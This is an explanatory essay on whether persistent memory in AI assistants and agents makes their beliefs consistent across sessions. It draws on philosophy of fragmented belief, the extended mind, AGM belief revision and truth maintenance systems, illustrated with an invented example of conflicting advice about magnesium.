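# Does persistent memory make an AI system's beliefs consistent across sessions?

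## What persistent memory is and what integration would require

Persistent memory, in an AI system built on a large language model, is information that the system keeps from one conversation and can use in a later one. Since 2024 it has become common in chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. It is also common in agents, which use a language model to work through a task over many steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser. An assistant with memory does not need to ask twice about a user's job or diet. It may also retrieve something it told the same user two months ago that contradicts what it is about to say. Whether it retrieves the earlier statement, and whether it then corrects either one, depends on what the memory holds and how the system reads it.

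### Why each session starts afresh

A language model computes every answer from its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. In ordinary use, talking to the model does not change them. The context window is the text the model can take into account while producing an answer, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has attached. A chat assistant seems to remember what the user wrote ten minutes ago because the software around the model puts the earlier messages back into the window with each new one.

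A session is one conversation or one agent run. When it ends, the system discards the working context. The session does not change the model's weights, so the next one starts with none of the old text. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, says, "When a session ends, any state the agent built up is gone." Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this property statelessness in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory mechanisms, and say it causes agents to lose logical consistency over long tasks and repeat old errors.

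A memory store is text or data that the system keeps outside the weights and makes available to later sessions. The model has no direct view of the store: something has to copy entries from it into the context window. Retrieval is the selection of entries to copy for a given query. Luo and colleagues write the arrangement roughly like this:

$$m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

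Here $M$ is the whole store, $o_t$ is what the system has just observed (for a chat assistant, the user's latest message) and $m_t$ is the part of the store that retrieval picks out. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, produces its answer or action $a_t$ from the fixed instructions $I$, the observation and the retrieved part. $M$ enters the second formula only through $m_t$, so an entry can stay in the store for a year without affecting any answer. In another survey, *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) likewise note that state is inert if an agent writes it but never reads it.

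Loading a memory into the context window does not ensure that the model will use it well. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long context.

A system's weights, context window and memory store can each supply a different answer to the same question. A belief, in the functional sense, is information that the system relies on in its answers and actions, whether or not it has inner experience. In this sense, a system with memory can hold beliefs in several places at once.

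### Four common forms of memory

Each saved fact is a short entry containing one item. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a name, a favourite colour and dietary preferences as examples. The system writes an entry when the user asks it to or when it judges a detail useful.

A user profile is a summary of a user that the system writes from past chats and loads into new ones. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older version of Claude's memory that rewrote its summary every 24 hours and supplied it to each new conversation outside a project. A profile is always in the context window, but it loses detail because it condenses months of conversation into a few paragraphs.

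Search over past chats leaves the transcripts unchanged and looks up passages when they seem relevant. Unlike a list of facts about the user, it preserves the assistant's own words. But the assistant has to run a search to use them, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT searches the history only when earlier context is likely to improve the answer.

Agent notes, also called a scratchpad, are files that an agent writes for its own later use. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes the routine: the agent looks through its memory directory before it starts a task, opens the files that seem relevant, works, and writes down what it has learned and how far it has got. The next session begins by reading those files. An agent with many notes cannot load them all. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore reads only the beginning of an index file at the start of a session and opens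 the detailed files when it needs them, as Anthropic explains in the program's documentation. (Some systems also run a separate job between sessions that rewrites the store, known as consolidation.)

Many products combine these forms, and many divide the store. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project a user sets up. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that in Claude Tag, a version of Claude for shared workspaces, a private channel has its own store. There are good privacy reasons for this separation, but it also means the system may never compare two statements held in separate stores.

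### What the memory is about

The content of a store matters at least as much as its form, and it falls into three kinds.

- Beliefs about the user: she lives in Leeds, she is vegetarian, she prefers short answers.
- Beliefs about the world or a task: the test suite needs a local database, the supplier has raised its prices.
- Commitments: a stance, a piece of advice, a promise or a plan that the system itself gave in an earlier session.

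(Ding and colleagues use "commitments" more narrowly, for tasks and obligations that are still open. Advice that the assistant gave and the user followed would not count for them. It counts here.)

Developers of consumer assistants have built memory mainly to store beliefs about the user. Anthropic says Claude remembers the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, their communication and coding preferences, and the details of ongoing work. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory holds the user's preferences and details. Neither description mentions the assistant's own past opinions. Chat search can recover those opinions, but only as a by-product of keeping transcripts.

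Agent notes are a partial exception. Claude Code's notes include a category for ongoing work, deadlines and decisions, so a decision from last week's session can be saved. Another category holds the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed. But that category records the user's judgment of an approach, and an opinion that nobody confirmed or corrected has no obvious place in the notes.

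This bias towards the user affects how conflicts can be resolved. If the store lists both Leeds and York as the user's current home, the system can ask her which is right. But resolving a conflict between two pieces of the assistant's advice requires comparing the reasons for each, which a short entry about the user leaves out.

### Two views of what memory does

According to the integration view, persistent memory brings conflicts among past beliefs to light and leads the system to resolve them. A record of past sessions lets a system compare what it said in March with what it says in May, which it could not do otherwise. A model that can spot a contradiction between two pages of a contract should also be able to spot one between two pages of its own history. Luo and colleagues come close to this view when they name consistency over long periods as the main reason people began building memory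 for agents. In their account, memory keeps the agent's picture of its surroundings accurate, its persona uniform and its goals fixed. This is evidence of what builders wanted memory to do, but memory may fall short of that purpose.

On the extra-store view, persistent memory is one more context-dependent source that the system consults selectively. Philosophers call something similar in people fragmentation. Supporters of this view can start from the formula above, since retrieval selects entries for relevance to the current query and doesn't favour entries that contradict one another. Without memory, the assistant could already be inconsistent because its weights supported different answers to different wordings. Memory adds saved facts, a profile and old transcripts, each of which can conflict with the weights and with the others.

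Both surveys give some support to this second reading. Ding and colleagues find that updates to a store tend to be local edits, in which a system replaces one fact but rarely re-examines the summaries, skills or commitments it derived from the old one. Luo and colleagues define reflection as a process in which an agent reviews finished work and writes a corrected lesson. In their notation the lesson joins the store by set union, $M \leftarrow M \cup \{m'\}$. Union never removes anything, so unless another process deletes the original record, the mistake and its correction both remain available for retrieval. An outdated entry can match a query just as well as a current one because, as they point out, it may be false and still be on topic.

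The two views predict different things:

| Situation | Integration view | Extra-store view |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks one question in two wordings, or in two projects | The answers agree, because the system has settled the matter | The answers vary with what retrieval brings up |
| Two entries contradict each other | The system corrects, qualifies or withdraws one | Both stay, and either may guide an answer |
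| The user does not mention the conflict | The system raises it | The conflict passes without comment |
| The user corrects one entry | Conclusions that depended on it change too | Those conclusions stay as they were |
| The history grows longer | Consistency improves | There are more entries that can disagree |

The two views agree on a lot, so some evidence can't help us choose between them. Both predict that an assistant will answer better when retrieval supplies the right fact, so ChatGPT remembering the name of a user's dog favours neither. Consistent answers don't distinguish the views either. An assistant without memory may give the same advice in March and in May because the same weights produced it both times. To support the integration view, we need a case where the earlier and later beliefs differ and the system responds to the difference.

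A system can also integrate some of its beliefs without integrating all of them. For example, it might keep a consistent belief about the user's address across sessions but still give advice in one session that conflicts with its advice in another.

### Five steps from conflict to integration

For memory to integrate two conflicting beliefs, five things have to happen:

1. The system records both items.
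2. Both come into the same context window.
3. The system notices the conflict without a prompt from the user.
4. It resolves the conflict for a reason.
5. The result reaches dependent beliefs and other contexts.

Step 1 depends on what the system stores, and a system that stores only facts about the user will fail this step for most conflicts between commitments. Step 2 depends on retrieval and on how the memory stores are separated. The system can bring the two items together when it checks a new entry against old ones, or later, when it retrieves both to answer a question.

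The phrase "without a prompt" in step 3 excludes an easy version of the task, in which the user points out the contradiction, for example by writing "these two notes contradict each other, which is right?"

Step 4 excludes lucky guesses. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". The warning concerns instructions that people write for the agent, but the relevant failure is the same: the system has both items in its context window and acts without a reason for choosing between them. Recency is a good reason to choose one home address over another, but a poor reason to choose between medical opinions, where the later answer may be worse.

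Step 5 asks whether the system has changed its view or only its latest sentence.

A failure at any step stops the process, so a system can be moderately reliable at each step and still perform poorly overall. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the system would integrate about a third of its conflicts ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). These figures are made up, and real steps are surely not independent, but a good score on one step, such as recall, is still weak evidence of how well the whole chain works.

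### An invented example: advice about magnesium

Suppose that in March a user asks an assistant whether to take magnesium for sleep, and the assistant advises against it, saying the evidence is thin. In May the user asks in a new session what might help with sleep, and the assistant recommends magnesium. The user buys some and tells the assistant. The memory store now holds two entries, "user sleeps badly" and "user takes magnesium".

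Both entries are true, and they are compatible. A program that combed the store for contradictions would find none. Integration has failed at step 1, because the system has recorded two facts about the user and neither piece of advice. Better retrieval would not help, and neither would a cleverer model, since there is no conflict in the store for it to find. (With Claude's default settings the store would be emptier still: Anthropic's assistant does not save health topics unless the user turns that option on.)

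The memories that are stored can make matters slightly worse. In July the user asks for an evening routine, retrieval supplies "user takes magnesium", and the assistant includes the tablets in the plan as a settled habit. The assistant had recommended the magnesium itself, but the memory presents it as a fact about the user and doesn't show where it came from. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the post that introduced the feature, stated that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". ChatGPT can now list some of the sources behind a response, which would help a user who checked them.

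If the assistant can search past chats, step 1 succeeds because the transcripts from March and May both contain the advice. In July the user asks, "Should I keep taking magnesium?" The search may return both chats or only the one from May. If it returns only the May chat, the assistant confirms its recommendation and the process stops at step 2.

If the assistant receives both chats, it may still answer from the May one without mentioning the March one, which is a failure at step 3. Or it may mention both and side with May because it is later, which fails step 4 because a later date doesn't make the advice better. A proper resolution could favor either chat. The assistant might explain that it has found a stronger trial since March, or that nothing has changed since then and the May recommendation was a mistake.

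Suppose the assistant settles on the March view. For step 5, it has to add a note to the entry "user takes magnesium" saying that it no longer recommends magnesium. It also has to change the evening routine, even if the user keeps that in a separate project. When the user asks in August what to pack for a holiday, the assistant should not list the tablets as a sleep aid.

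## Philosophical arguments about memory and divided belief

The extra-store view has a history in philosophy that predates chat assistants. Philosophers who studied inconsistent beliefs in people concluded that a person often has several bodies of information, each guiding part of what she does, and may go for years without comparing them.

### Fragmented belief in people

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway near it ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, but Lewis did not believe every sentence, or even the conjunction of these three. He explained this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments and that different fragments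 guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how a person with these beliefs would behave. If asked to point north while standing on Nassau Street, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the track. He never acts as if he thinks the geometry of Princeton is impossible, so Egan sees little use in describing him as having one inconsistent set of beliefs. Egan instead describes him as having two consistent sets, only one of which guides his behavior at a time.

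Lewis also gave a definition of what such a person believes. Suppose that the whole body of beliefs $C$ consists of the fragments $F_1, \dots, F_n$. Then a sentence $p$ is true according to $C$ if at least one fragment implies it:

$$C \Vdash p \quad\text{if and only if}\quad F_i \models p \ \text{ for some } i$$

So $p$ and $q$ can each be true according to $C$ while "$p$ and $q$" is not, when no single fragment implies both. Lewis also accepted a stricter definition as legitimate, which requires every fragment to imply the sentence. The invented assistant that advised against magnesium in March and recommended it in May holds both opinions on the first definition and neither on the stricter one. The integration view instead predicts that the assistant has settled on a single opinion.

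Lewis thought that a data bank or an encyclopedia could be fragmented in the same way. He noted that the logician Nuel Belnap had discussed how a question-answering computer might isolate contradictions in its data, but had declined to suggest that people might do the same. Isolating a contradiction doesn't resolve it, however. Lewis resolved his by putting his beliefs together and concluding that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest. Neither fragment had contained that answer, so a memory system that settles conflicts by keeping the newer of two entries could not have reached it.

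Robert Stalnaker's case for fragmentation in *Inquiry* (1984) starts from a theory of belief. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. This account doesn't require all of a person's dispositions to come from one belief state. Egan retells a later case of Stalnaker's about a shrewd chess player who can't put his knowledge into words. In Egan's version, the player plays an expert game while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their games. Two belief states guide him at once, so a description of his beliefs has to mention the task as well as the time and place.

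*Seeing and believing* (Egan, 2008) argues that divided belief is not always a defect that more processing power would fix. If some of a person's ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, she may do better to keep their results apart, so that a false belief misdirects only part of her behaviour and does not lead her to infer other false beliefs. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that writes down whatever its user asserts. Separate memory stores may prevent the assistant from comparing statements made in different projects, but they also keep a false statement in one project from affecting the others. The argument helps to decide how much integration is desirable, but it does not establish how much integration memory produces.

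### Access tables

Suppose a hacker in the early 1980s has a telephone number and needs its owner's name. An ordinary phone book contains the answer, but he would have to read hundreds of pages to find it. A reverse phone book, sorted by number, contains the same listings and lets him find the name at once. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this example to argue that a list of what someone knows cannot explain what they do unless it also includes the conditions under which they can access each piece of information.

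Each row of their access table lists an "elicitation condition", a kind of situation in which the person has to choose or answer, and the information immediately available to her in that situation. In one of their examples, Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name but can't give her name when he hears the number. His table therefore has the information in the name-to-number row and nothing in the number-to-name row.

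The table yields predictions once we know what the person wants. In the version with probabilities, each condition $c$ has its own probability function $P_c$, and the rational actions in that condition are those that maximise expected utility:

$$\sum_w P_c(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Here $w$ is a way the world might be, and $U(a,w)$ measures how good action $a$ would be if $w$ were the case. The formula uses only $P_c$, so correcting one row changes behaviour only in that condition.

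Elga and Rayo argue that saying a confused person believes two contradictory things doesn't capture how that person will behave. They describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a beardless face. A second witness does the reverse. "Believes both" describes the two equally well, although they behave differently in every test. Similarly, we learn little from finding a contradiction in an AI system's memory store until we know which entry guides which answers.

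Elga and Rayo don't require the rows to match parts of a brain. They want the notation to work even for creatures whose minds are built in radically different ways, which makes it suitable for a language model with a memory store. Here is a table for the magnesium example, on the assumption that the assistant's chat search returns only the conversation from May:

| Question put to the assistant | Information available without a store | Information available with a store |
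|---|---|---|
| "Should I take magnesium for sleep?" | The evidence for it is thin | The evidence for it is thin |
| "What might help with sleep?" | Magnesium may help | Magnesium may help |
| "Can you plan my evenings?" | Nothing about this user | The user sleeps badly and takes magnesium |
| "What did you tell me about magnesium?" | Nothing | The assistant recommended it in May |

The store has filled two rows that were empty. The first two rows disagree as they did before, and the last row now disagrees with the first as well. (A real system would probably retrieve "user takes magnesium" for the first two questions too. But that entry contains no reason for or against the tablets.)

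A memory store could make the rows agree. If it held an entry such as "compared the March and May advice; the evidence is thin; do not recommend", and retrieval supplied that entry for all four questions, the assistant would have one opinion. But someone or something would have to write that entry, and retrieval would have to find it even if the questions shared few words.

A user profile has an advantage here because the system loads it every time, so its contents reach every row. But Lewis's case shows that shared information doesn't always help. Both of his fragments included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, and that belief made his other two incompatible.

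### Norby's case against fragments

Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), argues that talk of fragments only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. His first argument is that if fragments were real parts of the mind, they ought to match divisions that psychologists have found, such as the separate systems for remembering animals and tools. But whether a memory comes to mind depends on how recently and how often the person has recalled it, and on the cues present. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". These cues vary from memory to memory within a single system. A picture of an octopus can bring up facts about octopuses and leave beliefs about spiders dormant, even when the two sets of beliefs conflict. Fragments would therefore have to cut across the psychologists' divisions.

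If fragments are only a useful model, Norby replies, the model still has to be informative about behaviour. A defender might propose a law that if you believe $p$, you will act as if $p$ is true whenever the fragment containing $p$ is active. But Norby finds no meaning for "active" except that the fragment is guiding your behaviour, so the law says only that you act as if $p$ is true when you act as if $p$ is true. The defender can rescue the law by adding the conditions under which each belief comes to mind, but then those conditions explain the behaviour without the fragments, and we can drop them.

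One can still make the weaker claim that someone who believes $p$ will act as if $p$ is true in some circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of some states that are not beliefs. Suppose a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. For those few minutes, you act as if the tooth were gold without believing it. Stalnaker called this attitude acceptance.

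Elga and Rayo, who cite Norby, concede that a table with extremely narrow conditions would be a mere list of dispositions. They want conditions narrow enough to capture most of what the person is disposed to do, but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) offers a different solution, treating fragmentation as a claim about how the mind stores information. This gives the idea real content and means that psychologists could refute it. Egan regards the choice of constraints as an open and urgent question for anyone who uses fragments.

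The dispute is easier to settle for AI systems because engineers can inspect the memory store. If an assistant keeps a memory for one project and never loads it elsewhere, that memory is literally a fragment, so Norby's doubt about whether fragments are real doesn't apply to it. His argument is much stronger against fragments in a single large store that the system searches by relevance. Each query retrieves its own selection of entries, these selections overlap, and rewording a query changes what it retrieves. An engineer would therefore learn more from the retrieval rule than from any list of fragments.

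None of this supports the integration view. Norby agrees that people with conflicting beliefs act on one belief in some situations and on another in others. He objects to one explanation of this, but the one he prefers, based on cues and recency, makes behaviour depend on context just as much.

The point about acceptance is a harder problem, because defining belief functionally, as information that a system relies on, has the same weakness. When the assistant builds an evening routine around magnesium tablets, it may be relying on the claim that they work or going along with the user's habit, and we can't tell which from one answer. Norby says that, on the standard view, a believer acts on her belief across a wide range of circumstances. An investigator therefore has to ask the assistant whether the tablets work in several settings, including some where it can't go along with the user.

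### Whether a memory store holds beliefs

Someone might object that the entries in an AI system's memory store are only text for the system to read, not beliefs. Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered the human version of this problem in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, while Inga has an ordinary memory. Both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decide to go. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

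Clark and Chalmers limited this claim to records used the way Otto uses his notebook. He consults it whenever it is relevant, can get the information without difficulty, and automatically endorses what he reads. He also endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook, though they were unsure whether this last condition was necessary.

A user profile meets the standard of ready availability fairly well. A transcript that the assistant has to search for meets it less well, and an entry in another project's store doesn't meet it at all. By this standard, some stored entries qualify as beliefs and others don't, depending on whether and how easily the assistant can retrieve them.

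Automatic endorsement creates a tension with integration. An assistant that acts on every entry it retrieves fully meets the endorsement condition, but it will also act on outdated entries and could store many beliefs without integrating any of them. Checking entries before use makes an assistant better able to correct mistakes, but its store then looks more like a reference book that it consults. Endorsement and integration are probably compatible, since people rely on most of their memories without question and begin to doubt one when something else conflicts with it. An assistant that endorsed its entries by default and doubted them when a conflict appeared would meet Clark and Chalmers's condition about as well as human memory does.

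Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised what has become the main objection to the notebook argument. They argue that Clark and Chalmers wrongly infer that the notebook is part of Otto's mind from the fact that his mind interacts closely with it. A pen interacts closely with the hand that holds it but isn't part of the hand. On their view, Otto's beliefs are in his head, and he learns the address afresh each time he reads it. One could similarly object that an AI system's memory files are separate from the model, which comes to "believe" an entry only when it appears in the context window.

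Elga and Rayo discuss a similar proposal about ordinary memory, that a memory becomes a belief only when the person recalls it. They point out that such a theory must still specify which memories she can recall under which conditions, and that this specification serves the same purpose as an access table. So the dispute about notebooks matters less to the two views of AI memory than one might expect. Whether the May recommendation is a dormant belief or just a line in a file, we still need to know which questions make the assistant retrieve it and whether the assistant compares it with the advice from March.

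It matters who the believer is. One set of weights serves many users, each with a different memory store, so "this user takes magnesium" can't be a belief of the weights alone. If anything believes it, it is the combination of the weights, that user's store and the retrieval that links them. Changing any of the three can change what the combination believes. If a developer replaces the model, for instance, the new one works from stored conclusions that it did not reach and might not have reached.

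### The argument that memory leads to coherence

A person who keeps a diary can catch herself changing her mind. An AI system that stores its conclusions should be able to do the same, and to do it more thoroughly, since it can read faster than any diarist. Stated in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The system stores the conclusions it reaches, along with the facts it receives.
2. When a related question comes up, it retrieves those conclusions.
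3. It reasons well enough to see when two of them conflict.
4. It has reason to settle the conflict, because incompatible conclusions lead to bad plans.
5. It stores the settled conclusion and reuses it, so that agreement spreads.

If all five premises hold, the system's beliefs become more coherent the longer it runs. Each premise matches one of the five steps from conflict to integration, so a reader can see where the argument is well supported and where it assumes what it needs to prove.

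Storage is the easiest requirement to meet, at least for agents that keep working notes, and engineers can add it where it is missing. But a stored conclusion is of limited use without the reasons for it. Otto's notebook lists the museum's address as 53rd Street. If another page listed it as 54th, he could not tell from the two addresses which was right.

Retrieval is harder, as an example from Elga and Rayo shows. They ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who read the question already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but they still have to think. The example partly supports the argument, because reflection can make old information available for a new purpose. It also shows that having the information is not enough to make it available. Like the ordinary phone book, a store sorted by relevance to the current question may contain two conflicting entries in plain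 text but offer no quick way to look up conflicts.

The premise about reasoning looks safe for systems that can already find contradictions in a contract. Yet Egan reports a case from a very capable friend. A thunderstorm cut the power to the friend's house in the middle of a film, and he or she went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer instead. The friend knew perfectly well that computers need electricity and did not apply the knowledge. Someone asked directly whether the computer would work would have answered correctly, and an assistant asked to check two pages for contradictions is in that easier position. Even with both entries in its context window, an assistant busy planning a user's evenings may be more like the friend on the stairs. (The article *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes limits that come from divided belief states from limits in how a thinker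 processes representations. A conflict that the assistant overlooks when both entries are in front of it belongs with the processing limits, and better storage would not fix it.)

Rayo and Elga's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* offers a reason for a system to settle conflicts among its beliefs. In their decision theory for fragmented agents, rationality often requires trains of thought that make a state of mind more unified. This is the best philosophical support for the argument, but their agent chooses what to think about next by expected utility, so it should pursue a conflict only when doing so is worth the effort. An assistant that has thirty seconds to plan an evening routine may have no good reason to examine its advice from March. The theory also describes what a rational agent ought to do, and experiments are needed to find out whether a trained language model does it.

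The argument is weakest at its last premise, about reuse. Egan points out that if new evidence updated every fragment equally, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be a mystery how anyone became fragmented. In people, updates reach some fragments and miss others. A person may even give up a belief after learning that the evidence for it was bad, but keep the conclusions she drew from it. An AI system does the same when it corrects an entry about magnesium but doesn't change the evening routine based on it.

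Reusing earlier answers can also produce agreement without resolving a conflict. Suppose the assistant finds its May recommendation of magnesium, repeats it in July, and stores that answer. It then finds two chats that recommend magnesium. Each repetition makes the recommendation easier to retrieve, so by the autumn the assistant is very consistent, even though it has never considered the objection from March. Someone who measured only whether its answers agreed would count this as a success for the integration view.

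All five premises could be true of an agent that works on one long project, writes down its reasons, and sets aside time to compare old conclusions with new ones. Memory would then make its beliefs more coherent, at least on the matters it revisits. The argument gives much less reason to expect this from an assistant that stores short facts about its user and is asked about magnesium three times a year, in different words each time.

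## What resolving a conflict takes, and what it costs

After an assistant notices that its March advice about magnesium conflicts with its May advice, it still has to decide which to give up and what else to change as a result. Logicians and computer scientists were working on this problem for databases long before language models had memory, and psychologists have studied how people handle it.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

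The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in their 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, that contains everything its members logically imply. Nobody believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read $K$ as what a person is committed to accepting, given what she believes.

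The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) distinguishes three operations on such a set. Expansion adds a sentence $p$ with all its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction removes $p$, along with enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it, so one can build it from the other two:

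$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Here $*$ stands for revision, $\div$ for contraction, $+$ for expansion and $\neg p$ for "not $p$". To revise by $p$, a person first stops believing that $p$ is false and then adds $p$.

AGM revision has three main requirements. The result must include the new sentence. It must also be consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. And the person should give up as few of her old beliefs as she can.

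These demands can leave open which sentence to drop. For example, an assistant that schedules meetings has two entries about a user's colleague, "Dana works in the Leeds office" ($p$) and "if Dana works in the Leeds office, she has Fridays off" (if $p$ then $q$). Then the user writes that Dana doesn't have Fridays off (not $q$). The three sentences are inconsistent together, but dropping any one of them removes the inconsistency.

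| Sentence to drop | What would justify dropping it |
|---|---|
| Dana works in the Leeds office | She has moved to another office |
| If she works in Leeds, she has Fridays off | The office has changed its hours, or Dana is an exception |
| She doesn't have Fridays off | The user has confused her with someone else |

Logic alone doesn't determine which row to choose. The new sentence must be accepted, which rules out the last row, but the assistant still has to choose between the first two. AGM does this with a "selection function", which picks the best of the largest sets of old sentences that don't conflict with the new one. If several sets tie, the assistant keeps only the sentences they have in common. In this example, the two candidate sets contain one sentence each and have none in common, so an assistant that ranked them equally would lose both entries.

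Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, a ranking he called epistemic entrenchment. A law of nature explains much, so a person should usually keep it and give up a single observation instead. By that standard the assistant might keep the rule about Fridays, which presumably applies to everyone in the Leeds office, and drop the belief that Dana works there, but that could easily be the wrong choice. The ranking requires knowledge of offices and of Dana, and a typical memory entry contains little to rank it by except perhaps a date.

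The requirement to give up little is hard to state precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM requirements for revision allow a person to discard every old belief as soon as one of them conflicts with something new. An assistant that wiped its memory at the first contradiction would meet these requirements. Logicians have since proposed extra conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the conflict.

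Recovery, a related demand on contraction, causes the opposite problem. It requires that a person who gives up a belief and later regains it also regains everything she lost with it. Suppose she reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. If a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, recovery would also restore her beliefs in the son and the daughter, although her only source for them was the novel.

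### When the newest item should lose

A memory system that always overwrites an old entry with a new one fully meets AGM's first requirement. Whether that is sensible depends on why the entries differ.

Sometimes beliefs conflict because the world has changed. Logicians call the response to such a change "updating", and reserve "revision" for learning something new about a world that has stayed the same. In the encyclopedia's example, someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If she hears that it is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she hears instead that somebody has just put a book there, she should not rule out the magazine, because it may have been there all along.

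For an assistant, "the user lives in York" could call for either response. If she has moved from Leeds, the old entry was true when the assistant stored it, and so was anything the assistant inferred about her life at the time. If she never lived in Leeds, those inferences are suspect too. Dating each entry lets "lives in Leeds, March" and "lives in York, May" both stay in the store without conflict, but the assistant still can't tell from the dates whether the March entry was a mistake.

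In other cases the newer statement is worse. The user may misremember something, or the assistant may have given careful advice in March and careless advice in May. Theories of non-prioritised revision allow for this by dropping the rule that the new item must be accepted. In one version, semi-revision, the person adds the new sentence to her list and then restores consistency by removing the sentences with the least value, which may include the new one. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, she keeps a protected core of beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts it. Selective revision lets her accept part of a message, so the scheduling assistant could record that Dana is working this Friday without concluding that she works every Friday.

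Each of these methods needs a judgment about credibility that the logic doesn't supply. A protected core stops a user from talking an assistant out of a well-supported belief, which gives some defence against sycophancy, the habit of shifting towards what the user wants to hear. But it also protects any mistake that gets into the core. Always keeping the newest entry is at least easy to apply and predictable, though it works better for home addresses than for advice.

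### Keeping a record of reasons

AGM's logically closed sets don't separate what a person learned directly from what she inferred. A later variant does, by starting from a belief base, a list of the beliefs she holds independently of the others. A memory store is much more like a belief base than a closed set, since it is finite and doesn't include everything that follows from its entries.

The encyclopedia gives an example in which the difference matters. Abe believes, separately, that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. At this point they agree about both the party and Smith. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it,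 but Bob now expects her not to.

An assistant that stores "recommend magnesium" as a separate entry is in Abe's position. It may learn that the trial behind the recommendation was faulty, delete the entry about the trial, and keep recommending magnesium. To behave like Bob, it needs a record that links the recommendation to the trial.

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) was designed to keep such records. As de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, describes this kind of system, one program draws inferences and a second records what each inference rests on. The second program marks every item as "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). When an item goes out, anything that depends on it goes out too, unless it has another justification. For the magnesium case, the records might look like this:

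- "Recommend magnesium" rests on "a trial found that it helps sleep".
- "Put the tablets in the evening routine" rests on "recommend magnesium".

If the assistant withdraws the trial as evidence, it also drops the recommendation based on the trial and the routine based on the recommendation. But it keeps the routine if the user's doctor has also prescribed the tablets, because the prescription is a second justification. Carrying a correction through to the beliefs that depend on it is the last of the five steps to integration.

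When a contradiction appears, the system also uses the records to trace it back to the assumptions that produced it. It then reconsiders one of those assumptions, even if it has made others more recently, and stores the conflicting combination so that it won't try it again. The records show which assumptions are involved but not which of them is false.

Adding this to a language model would be hard. In Doyle's kind of system, the program that draws an inference also supplies its premises, so the system can record what the inference depends on. Engineers can log which entries were in a language model's context window when it answered, but the log doesn't show which of them affected the answer or what the weights contributed. They could ask the model to write down its reasons, but if those reasons were incomplete or inaccurate, a retraction could miss conclusions that it should reach.

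Johan de Kleer, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected to another requirement of these systems, that everything marked "in" be consistent. He worked on programs that diagnosed faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts what the circuit will do, and compares the prediction with measurements. In a faulty circuit the two eventually differ, which narrows the fault to a particular group of components. The program needs to keep several incompatible assumptions while it works out which one is wrong.

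His solution was to label each item with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. His example uses only letters, so we illustrate it with an agent planning an office move. The agent has one note that the old lease ends in June ($A$) and another that the new office opens in September ($C$). From $A$ it infers that the team will leave the old office in June. From $C$ it infers that the team will stay there until September. From the two together it infers that the company will never pay rent on both offices at once. Then it notices that the team can't both leave in June and stay until September.

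| Conclusion | Label before the conflict | Label after the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The team leaves in June | $\{A\}$ | $\{A\}$ |
| The team stays until September | $\{C\}$ | $\{C\}$ |
| The company never pays double rent | $\{A, C\}$ | none |

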